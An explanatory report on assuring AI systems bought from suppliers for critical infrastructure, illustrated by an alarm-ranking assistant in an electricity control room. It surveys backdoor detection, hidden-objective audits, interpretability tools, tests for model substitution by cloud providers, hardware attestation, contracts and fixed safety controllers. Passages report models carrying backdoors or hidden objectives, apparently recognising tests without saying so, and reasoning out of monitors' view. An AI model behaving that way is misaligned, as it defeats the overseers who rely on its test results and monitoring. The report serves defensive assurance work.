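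These invented rates would hold only if the backdoors in the scanner's trials resembled those of real attackers. An attacker who can obtain the scanner can run it before releasing a model and keep only the backdoors it misses. Every published detector has this problem, and researchers cannot measure it by testing backdoors they made themselves.

More access seems to help. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that it had trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Four teams are too few to give a detection rate, and they knew there was something to find. An auditor of a commercial model would not know that, and might stop too soon.

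| Method | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying test cases | Answers only | Misses any trigger the testers don't try |
| Scanning for a trigger | Model files | Attackers may design backdoors that pass |
| Monitoring internal activity | The model as it runs | May react only once the trigger appears |
| Reconstructing the trigger rule | Weights and many known triggers | No examples before an incident |
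| Comparing separately trained models | Answers from each | The models may share a fault |

The last method, comparing models, is the only one besides replaying tests that the electricity company could use on its own. The agencies' guidance suggests training several models on different data and investigating when one disagrees with the rest. An operator could adapt this by sending the same alarms to models from two developers. If a trigger arrived and only one model had the backdoor, the rankings would suddenly differ. However, two models will also disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The agencies warn that the approach takes extra resources and may not be practical where the risk is lower.

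### Looking inside the model

The ideal evidence would be a complete explanation of how a model works, which an expert could use to find any hidden behaviour. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, spent years pursuing something like this, but a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved its focus to work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

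Translating a model's internal activity into text has worked better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method in which one copy of the model turns a set of internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. But training doesn't directly reward the description for being true, and a fluent description can still be wrong.

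Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions pointed to cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not say so in its answers. Other methods supported this finding, which is valuable to anyone who relies on test scores. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, automated auditors also did better with the method than without it, and those using it could succeed even without the training data.

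Examiners need such tools more now that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on models' internal activity, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

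Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, goes further and argues that no method of this kind can be completely sound. A model calculates with long lists of numbers and uses language only at the beginning and end, so any translation of its calculations into words may lose something. The argument is convincing about guarantees, but it does not show how often the translations mislead in practice. A tool that exposes most hidden faults would still be worth using, though an auditor could not use it to certify that a model has none.

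Mickens therefore wants protections that work whatever happens inside the model. One is taint tracking, in which software labels all of the model's output and stops it from influencing certain parts of the system. In a control room, this could stop any text from the assistant reaching the equipment that opens circuit breakers. The protection would then depend on ordinary software, for which much stronger evidence is possible.

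### Proving the surrounding software correct

A formal proof can show that a program has a stated property for every possible input, and a second program can check each step of the proof. Until recently, this took too long for most software. Engineers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

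The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing has the same limitation as replaying alarms, because a clean run covers only the inputs tried. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The proof checker, Rocq, would reject an invalid step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. In the process, Claude found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

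The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests reach, in programs that do one thing at a time. They rely on mathematical models of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of chip few data centres use. A library could also satisfy the proof and still calculate the wrong result without crashing.

Proofs are beginning to cover more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the type of chip in most ordinary servers. The proof applies to the finished machine code, so it does not depend on the compiler (the tool that translates a programmer's code for the chip) being free of bugs.

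A proof can still mislead if it rests on a wrong description of what the program should do. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that the security company Cryspen made this mistake with ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum encryption standards that operators are now supposed to adopt. It says that Cryspen's formal description computed something different from the official standard for well over a year, and that the project had assumed the relevant proof instead of completing it. Cryspen has disputed the wider criticism. A verified program can also fail because of the software that runs it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, reports that fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in its supporting software.

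Nobody can yet give a comparable proof for the model behind the alarm assistant. "Ranks the most dangerous alarm first" is harder to state precisely than "does not crash", because it depends on what the alarms mean and what is happening on the network. The software firm could instead prove things about its own program, for example that every incoming alarm reaches the screen whatever the model outputs, or that alarms from a fixed list, such as those for live cables, always appear at the top. A backdoor could still scramble the order of the other alarms, and staff who relied on that order might read an important one too late.

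## Can a customer verify which model the cloud is running?

A test of the alarm assistant's model applies only to the copy tested. The cloud provider may be running a different copy next month, and its answers would reach the control room in the same form. Model substitution means serving a different or altered model from the one the supplier promised. A customer can check for this by comparing answers, which needs nobody's permission, or by asking for technical proof, which requires the provider's help.

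### Why the running model may differ

A hosted model can change in several ways:

- The provider may compress it. Developers usually store each of a model's numbers in 16 bits, and rounding them to 8 or 4 bits saves memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, which is too much for a single Nvidia H100 chip, but only 35 at 4 bits.
- The provider may switch to a newer or older version, or train the existing one further.
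- Somebody may alter the hidden instructions that accompany each request. This happened three times in 2025 to xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.
- The provider may route some requests to a cheaper model, perhaps only at busy times.
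- A fault may spoil the answers even though the model itself is unchanged.

Compressing a model often does little harm, but the effects vary. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several open models with their compressed 8-bit versions. Llama 3 70B's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 78.2% to 77.8%. The much smaller Llama 3 8B dropped from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test.

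Some switching between models is disclosed. If a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable, Anthropic can rerun it on an Opus model. In Anthropic's own apps this happens automatically and the user sees a notice, but companies that reach Claude through the programming interface have to set it up themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the interface labels each refusal so the customer's software can retry the request on another model. The filters also check files and search results that the model reads, so a batch of alarms about a suspected hacking attempt might conceivably trigger a switch. The electricity company would find out only if the software firm passed the notice on.

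Whether a change is ordinary engineering or deception depends on what the provider promised. A contract that specifies a model but not its numerical precision may leave the provider free to compress the model. If the provider promised the uncompressed model, secretly compressing it to save money is deception.

Many differences have innocent causes. The Chinese developer of the open Kimi models investigated complaints about versions hosted by other companies. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of the cases to wrong settings. Further tests still found widespread differences between outside hosts and the developer's own service.

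Faults can also affect one cloud much more than another. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the 2025 misrouting affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its worst, but peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand. A customer comparing the services from outside might have noticed a difference, but could not have told whether a fault or deliberate cost-cutting caused it.

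### Simple checks

The easiest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family or developer, but fewer than 5% of questions about size or compression got a reliable answer. A provider can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to give a false name.

Standard benchmarks often fail to detect compression, because many compressed models score within the normal variation between runs. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model.

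A customer with its own copy of an open model could compare its answers with the cloud's, but a useful test can't require them to match exactly, even with the randomness turned off in both copies. When Cai and colleagues compared answers to 100 questions this way, those from outside services never exactly matched those from their own machines. Different chips and programs round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference early in an answer can change every word after it.

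### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way to judge whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor sends the same questions many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. If the service is running that model, the two sets of answers should vary in the same way.

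The test measures how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The auditor then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

1. Find the average likeness between pairs of answers from the trusted copy.
2. Find the average likeness between pairs from the service, and add the two averages.
3. Find the average likeness between an answer from the trusted copy and one from the service, double it, and subtract it from the sum.

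In symbols, MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]. P is the trusted copy and Q is the service, p and p′ are two answers from P, q and q′ are two from Q, k counts the positions where two answers match, and E means the average.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the trusted copy and an answer from the service also match in 12 positions on average, the MMD is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match in only 9, the MMD is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

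Some difference will appear by chance even when the models are identical. To allow for this, the auditor can mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two groups and calculate the MMD again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows the range of values that chance alone produces. The test flags the service if the original value is larger than 95% of the random ones, so it will wrongly flag about one honest service in 20.

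A test's power is its chance of catching a substitution when one has happened. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, using 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each. It was very good at telling unrelated models apart, but weaker with closely related models, such as two sizes of Llama.

In the summer of 2024 the team tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a different model would have. No audit cost more than a dollar. Together AI's services passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses, and says he did not share the work with the company before publication.

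The 11 failures reflect only that summer and do not show that anyone cheated. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers, so customers of the other seven had little chance of knowing what to expect.

### Catching a provider that cheats only sometimes

A provider that uses a cheaper model for only some requests can still save money, and the substitution is much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of answers came from a compressed model, the MMD test did barely better than chance.

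Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this situation. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising each answer from the service would be if that model had written it. The score for one answer is

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest providers use different settings. A higher temperature, for example, makes a model's choice of words more random and shifts the scores of all its answers together. Mei and colleagues therefore find the temperature that best fits the whole batch, recalculate the scores, and count the answers that still score above 3. A substitute model produces a few answers with scores that no temperature can explain. The test flags a service if the count from 200 answers exceeds a limit of five to eight, depending on the model and the type of request.

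The team tried the test on 26 apparently honest services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. It wrongly flagged each service in at most 6.9% of audits. When a tenth of the answers were replaced, an audit of 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of detecting the change in 13 of 16 trials. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', caught none of the substitutions in the team's comparison. An audit cost at most 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

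In the remaining trials, which are the worrying ones for an operator, the substitute was the previous version of the same model. When it came from one outside host and the answers were short, the test caught it only 33% of the time. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when the previous version supplied a quarter of the answers. A supplier could therefore quietly send some requests to the previous version and still pass the test.

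The test also has to classify changes as honest or dishonest, and customers may classify them differently. In at least 79% of audits, it flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt. On short answers, it hardly ever flagged services that had compressed the model to 4 bits.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) looked for 4-bit compression directly, using a very small model. The number of questions needed is approximately

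m = ln(1/δ) / (εq),

where ε is the share of requests the provider diverts, q is the share of the substitute's answers that give it away, and δ is the chance of missing the substitution that the auditor will accept. For the best question q was 42%. If the provider diverts 10% of requests and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing this, the answer is about 72. For a poor question q was only 6%, barely above the false alarm rate of about 5%, so asking it more often would not have helped. An auditor who uses the formula has to know beforehand which questions work on the model in question.

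### When the model is closed

These tests become much harder to run on a closed model. Mei and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, and Gao and colleagues' needs a trusted copy to query. The alarm assistant's model has no public copy. If its developer also sells access directly, an auditor can use the developer's service as the reference for checking the cloud provider's copy. The auditor then has to trust the developer, and has no reference for checking the developer itself.

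*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to companies that resell access to models. The auditor asks the model to make simple random choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models differ in which answers they tend to give, so the pattern of choices works like a fingerprint. The auditor first asks five such questions 1,000 times each on the official service and records the answers. For each later audit of a reseller, the auditor asks the same questions only 50 times each, 250 requests in all, and compares the patterns with a standard statistical test.

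The researchers tried every pairing of 16 models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For each of the four models they examined more closely, a test of 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time on average. An audit cost less than five cents. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 15 of the 16 comparisons in each average involved a complete substitution. The average would stay above 99.5% even if the test wrongly flagged an honest reseller almost 8% of the time. The team aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%, at which an operator running the test weekly could expect two or three false alarms a year.

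Changes in settings cause many more false rejections. Some minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature, frequently made the test reject a genuine model. With larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, GPT-6 Sol failed every time. The electricity company can reach the model only through the assistant, whose system prompt is all about alarms. The software firm would therefore have to run the test, since it can send the five questions without that prompt.

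In simulations, Miao and colleagues also estimated the share of requests a reseller had diverted. With 250 requests and half of them diverted, the typical error was about six percentage points. They have not yet tried this on a live service that mixes models.

Customers most clearly need such tests when they buy from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in countries where the developers do not sell them. The researchers audited 24 model services from three of these resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint does not prove which model is running or what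 the reseller intended.

A hospital would probably not buy from an anonymous reseller, but one of its small software suppliers might, especially if the official service is expensive or unavailable in the supplier's country. The figures do not cover the large cloud providers, which the study did not count as resellers of this kind.

### Comparing a service with its own past

A customer without any trusted reference can still check whether a service has changed. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone, so Chauvin and colleagues only had to send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities. The test compares averages because the probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed.

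In trials on five small models, this method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

The team monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. It asked four providers about some of the earlier changes. Two did not reply, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details, so nobody outside the companies can say how many of the 37 were new models, new chips or something else.

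The method cannot show that the service was running the right model in the first place. It also works only if the provider returns probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. A provider that wants to hide a change can stop returning them.

A provider could also defeat all these statistical tests by recognising an audit and sending only the auditor's questions to the genuine model. Repeating the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot, as is asking for a random colour 50 times. Ordinary questions are harder to spot, so the software firm could mix old alarms into its normal traffic, though it would need a trusted source of answers to compare with the provider's.

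### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software loaded on it. It is part of confidential computing, in which chips protect data and programs from the people who run the machine. Attestation lets the customer check the machine instead of guessing from its answers:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
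2. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each program before running it. The program that serves the model does the same for the weights.
3. The customer sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
5. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with values that the developer has published. The random number shows that the statement is fresh, so the provider cannot replay an old one from an honest machine.
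6. If everything matches, the customer sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the machine.

The signed statement must also cover the encryption key for that connection. Otherwise the provider could show the customer one machine and send the alarms to another.

The method works for closed models because a developer can publish a hash of the weights without revealing them. The developer could publish a separate hash for each version it has approved, so the software firm could tell whether it was getting a compressed version.

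A hash only identifies a program, so somebody still has to establish that the program is trustworthy. Anyone can inspect an open program, but a closed one would need an independent auditor, who could examine the program and the model and publish the hashes of both. A customer could then check that the cloud is running the audited versions, which an audit report alone can't show.

Attestation would not have caught every fault behind Claude's worse answers in 2025. One came from a compiler bug. Anthropic had deliberately deployed the affected software, so attestation would have correctly confirmed that the machines were running it.

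### What the customer still has to trust

A customer that relies on attestation trusts the cloud provider less and the chip maker more. If the maker's keys leaked, an attacker could give a false machine a valid identity. A flaw in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, could let an attacker falsify the hashes or read protected data. Outsiders also do not yet know whether the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect the signatures used in attestation.

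The AI chip may also depend on other hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure environment in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. They add that commercial makers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. Attacks of this kind that researchers published in 2025 weakened the guarantees of such hardware against anyone with physical access to the machines. A bank that worries about remote hackers may accept that, but the gap is more serious if the customer suspects the cloud provider itself, because its staff have that access.

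Attestation is available for some AI chips. Microsoft's Azure began renting virtual machines with attestable H100 chips in 2024, and Google Cloud has since offered them too. An operator that runs an open model on such a machine can check its own set-up, but one that rents a closed model by the request needs the provider to pass on the signed statement. Cai and colleagues consider this dependence on the provider the main obstacle, because providers have to adopt the hardware and agree to offer the service.

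Speed is less of a problem. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100 chip, with and without the protection:

| | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

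In a 2025 test of a small model on a single chip, the delay was 11 milliseconds, too short for anyone in a control room to notice. A busy provider would lose only about 3% of its output. Large models have to pass data between many chips, and encrypting that traffic could slow them more.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could verify a model's score on an agreed test, can also cover individual answers. The provider sends each answer with a proof that the model with the published fingerprint produced it from the customer's question. A provider that used another model could not produce a valid proof in any practical amount of time.

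Like a valid signature on a file, such a proof does not show that the model ranks alarms well or has no backdoor.

The main drawback of these proofs is the computing time they need. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. According to Chauvin and colleagues, by 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove a calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in several minutes. The proof was only about 200 kilobytes. Computing times may have fallen further since, but leading models are far larger.

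Suppose a proof takes five minutes and the control room sends 500 batches of alarms a day. The proofs would take almost 42 hours of computing each day, so two machines could just keep up. Staff could read each ranking immediately and receive its proof later. A service that answers a million requests a day would need almost 3,500 machines for the proofs alone. Proving every answer might therefore be possible for one important customer long before it is affordable for a whole cloud.

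### Recomputing a sample

Checking a random sample of answers takes less work than checking them all. By the rule of three, if about 30 random checks find nothing wrong, the provider is probably cheating on fewer than a tenth of requests. Lowering that limit to one request in 100 takes about 300 checks. The auditor must choose which answers to check after the provider has delivered them, or the provider could cheat only on the others.

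Somebody with a copy of the model can check an answer by running the same request again. Ordinary randomness would make the new answer different, so the two sides can agree on a seed, a number that determines every random choice. *DiFR* (2025) describes such a check that tolerates small rounding differences between machines. A shared seed lets the checker examine each answer token by token, rather than rely on a statistical test that can show only that a batch of answers looks right overall.

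Another scheme, TOPLOC, has the provider send a short code summarising the model's internal calculations. The code is designed to stay similar when those calculations produce nearly the same numbers, unlike an ordinary hash. Chauvin and colleagues say this takes considerably less computation than a full proof, although it still needs the provider's cooperation.

The developer of a closed model is the obvious party to check a cloud provider's copy by recomputing its answers, because it has the weights and does not want a bad copy to damage its reputation. But the developer is also a supplier, so its check would not be third-party assurance. An independent auditor could do the same check if the developer gave it secure access to the model.

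*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way for an auditor to verify selected calculations without seeing the model's weights. It assumes that the provider wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. These assumptions are reasonable for a company cutting costs, but not for a spy who wants to alter a single answer during an emergency. The design also explicitly excludes attackers willing to use more computing power than an honest provider would.

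### The methods compared

The costs in the table come from different years and models, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | What a good result shows | Whom or what the customer trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test (Gao and colleagues) | Answers vary as the reference model's do | A trusted copy of the model | Under $1 per audit |
| Counting odd answers (Mei and colleagues) | Few answers look foreign to the claimed model | The customer's own copy of the weights | Up to 16 cents and eight minutes on a graphics processor |
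| Fingerprint of simple choices (Miao and colleagues) | The service chooses as the official one does | The developer's own service | Under 5 cents per audit, plus up to $1 for the reference |
| Tracking probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | The service has not noticeably changed | The service as it was at the start | About 14 cents a year |
| Hardware attestation | The machine loaded the published software and weights | Chip maker, firmware, whoever can touch the machine | About 3% of output on a busy machine |
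| Cryptographic proof | This answer came from the model with the published fingerprint | The cryptography and whoever published the fingerprint | Several minutes per calculation for a 13-billion-parameter model in 2024 |
| Recomputing a sample | The provider probably cheats rarely, if at all | Whoever recomputes the answers | The computing for each answer checked, and the provider's cooperation |

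## What must an operator keep checking, and what if a supplier fails?

An assurance report describes a period that has already ended, but the model behind the alarm assistant may change next week. Yet in the 2026 survey of British financial firms, more than 90% reported due diligence before buying AI, while only about half reported monitoring it afterwards. The contract partly determines what an operator can monitor, so the operator has to plan later checks before signing.

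### Terms to ask for

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) contains sample clauses for hospitals that buy AI. The council is a coalition of private American health organisations that advises the US government. The clauses below have little to do with medicine, so the electricity company could ask its software firm for the same terms. Many of the figures in them are starting points for negotiation.

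| Subject | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| Planned updates | Release notes 30 days ahead; a trial in the customer's test environment before release |
| Bad updates | The customer may delay or reject them; the supplier helps restore the old version |
| Incidents | Notice within 2 hours if critical, 24 hours otherwise |
| Audit | Inspection on 30 days' notice; the supplier fixes problems within 30 days |
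| The supplier's own suppliers | A list of all outside models, AI services and data providers; notice of changes; a right to reject subcontractors |
| Accuracy | A minimum figure, measured by an agreed method |
| Availability | 99.9% of each month, not counting scheduled maintenance |
| End of the product | At least 12 to 18 months' notice |
| Leaving | Data returned within 30 days in a usable format; up to 40 hours of help with the move |

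An operator should read the clauses before copying them. The sample termination clause lets either side leave for any reason on 90 days' notice, so a supplier that wanted to drop a product could use it to avoid the 12 to 18 months. The electricity company should keep the 90-day exit for itself. The guide also uses 72 hours both as the warning a supplier gives before installing a security patch and as the deadline for delivering one. During an attack, a customer may not want to wait three days for a patch.

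Compensation for outages is small. The sample clause gives the customer a 5% credit for each 0.1% of missing uptime. If an outage lasted fourteen and a half hours, like the one at AWS in October 2025, uptime for a 30-day month would fall to about 98%, and the credit would be about 95%. Assuming that percentage applies to the monthly fee, a company that pays £10,000 a month for its assistant would get back about £9,500, no matter how much harm the outage caused during the storm.

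A supplier can refuse any of these terms, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council lists one-sided contracts among the risks hospitals face. The software firm also can't promise more than its own suppliers promise it. In 2025, Anthropic's public policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. A firm that depends on one of these models can't guarantee it for another year, but it can promise to keep the assistant running on a different one.

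The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from supervision and from programmes in which firms test AI with the regulator's support. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the examples help firms apply existing rules to AI. They cover the treatment of customers, governance and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision, and it advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

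*FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator sees a risk of firms depending too much on these suppliers. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that in November the regulator reminded firms using AI agents that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their regulatory duties. A supplier's refusal to announce changes is therefore a poor excuse for a bank if one of those changes harms customers. The bank can look for changes itself or use the product for something less important.

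### Fixed versions and what they leave out

Many developers let customers either use a model name that always leads to the newest version or "pin" a dated version, which stays the same until the developer retires it. The electricity company should ask the software firm which version it has pinned and when that version will be retired. If the developer gives 60 days' notice and a full retest takes three weeks, the firm has a little over five weeks to fix whatever the test finds.

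Pinning a model does not stop the systems around it from changing. Faults in the systems that ran Claude made some of its answers worse in 2025. Ordinary software has the same problem. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind to avoid such accidents, but their setting applied only to the program itself. The fault was in a separate file of threat information that CrowdStrike sent to everyone.

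The alarm assistant also has parts that can change separately, such as the system prompt, the filters and the extracts from manuals. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends requiring the customer's approval for updates that alter the model's architecture, default security settings, data processing or connections to other systems. A reworded system prompt arguably alters none of these, and neither does a model that the developer has retrained on new data without changing its design. The electricity company should therefore list both in the contract as changes that need its approval.

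### A private test set

The statistical audits of hosted models can reveal that a model has changed, but the company needs its own test cases to find out whether the change affects the control room. It could take 400 batches of old alarms, have its engineers agree on the right ranking for each, and run the batches through the assistant after every announced change. Running them weekly would also catch some unannounced changes.

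The best comparison looks at individual cases as well as the total. Say the old version ranks 380 of the 400 correctly and the new one 372:

1. Set aside the cases on which both versions do equally well or badly. Suppose this leaves 20, of which the new version fixes 6 and breaks 14.
2. If the new version were no worse overall, each of the 20 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin.
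3. The chance of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is about 6%.

The decline could therefore be due to chance, though it probably isn't. Engineers should also read the 14 new failures. If one of them is a live cable in the street ranked at the bottom of the list, the company has good reason to reject the update regardless of the statistics.

The test cases must stay private so that the supplier cannot tune its product to them. This is difficult with a hosted model, because every test sends the cases to the supplier's machines. The sample contract forbids a supplier from training or validating models on a customer's data without written consent, which helps if the supplier obeys it. The company can also hold back 100 cases and use them only to test major new versions.

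### Watching the assistant at work

Tests on old alarms cannot show how the assistant will handle new ones. If the electricity company installs switches whose alarms are worded differently, the assistant may get worse even though nobody has changed the model. This is one form of drift, a decline in accuracy as incoming data become less like the data the model was trained on. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends tracking the inputs as well as accuracy, response times and how often staff overrule the system. It also warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so someone should check those settings immediately after each update.

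An operator can easily record how often staff overrule the assistant, but the figure is hard to interpret. If it falls from 8% to 1%, the assistant may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking. The operator can test this by hiding the assistant's ranking for a few batches of alarms each week, asking staff to rank the alarms themselves, and comparing the two rankings. This takes little time on a quiet shift and keeps staff in practice.

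Operators need to count false alarms separately. If, for example, one batch in 500 contains a real emergency and the assistant wrongly marks 2% of the others as urgent, a control room with 500 batches a day would get about ten false warnings for every real one, even though the assistant is right about 98% of the time.

### What is different about industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice on using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries.

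A mistake in these systems can injure people before anyone notices it, so the agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. These models can invent plausible answers, and developers usually build some randomness into their output. Control room staff could send the assistant the same batch 20 times and check that the same alarm comes first each time, but they would learn only about that batch.

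The agencies say language models are currently used mostly in the business network, perhaps on data copied from the control system. They expect the models closer to the machinery to be mainly smaller ones that predict a particular thing. One example predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and if it is wrong, the company may replace a part too early. The alarm assistant doesn't fit this division well, because it is a language model that helps people make operational decisions. Staff still decide what to do, but they may make no decision about an alarm that the assistant has moved off the first screen.

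Equipment also lasts much longer than models. A relay that protects a power line may stay in service for 25 years. If each version of a model lasted two years, the operator would have to test about a dozen replacements during the relay's life. Older equipment often lacks standard data formats, which makes each new connection harder to build and test. Some control processes need an answer within a strict time limit, and a model in a distant data centre may respond too late.

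CISA and its partners suggest contract terms that the hospital guide lacks or treats less fully:

- The supplier should tell customers if it discovers signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- The operator, not the supplier, should control when AI features are on or off.
- The operator should ask whether the product can work on its own premises, or without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud.

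They also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back into it. An intruder who took over the assistant could then give bad advice but could not open a circuit breaker. A product that only needs to read alarms loses little under this restriction.

### How a fixed controller reduces the burden

The agencies recommend that any process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide beforehand how poor the AI's results must be to trigger this switch. A controller with fixed rules can also prevent some kinds of harm whatever the model does.

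Consider a water company that uses AI to set the speed of a pump and save electricity. Too much pressure could burst a pipe. A separate controller reads its own pressure gauge and stops the pump above a fixed limit. Engineers estimate the remaining risk roughly as follows:

dangerous events per day = dangerous commands per day × chance that the controller fails when needed.

If the AI gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 days and the controller fails once in 1,000 attempts, a dangerous event will happen about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. Without the controller, the company would have to show that the AI itself was that safe, which by the rule of three would take about three million days of testing without a dangerous command. With the controller, 3,000 days are enough, and a realistic simulation could supply most of them.

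The saving is real only if the AI and the controller fail independently. The controller needs its own gauge, and the AI must have no way to change the pressure limit. The calculation no longer holds if an attacker can alter both the AI and the controller. Somebody must also test the controller regularly, but an ordinary safety engineer can do this well because the controller has a few fixed rules and no supplier retrains it.

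The method also needs a safe state, a condition in which the equipment can do no harm. Stopping a pump for ten minutes is usually safe because the tanks still hold water. A ventilator has no such state, because switching it off may kill the patient. A controller that monitors only pressure will not detect the AI slowly emptying a reservoir at safe pressures.

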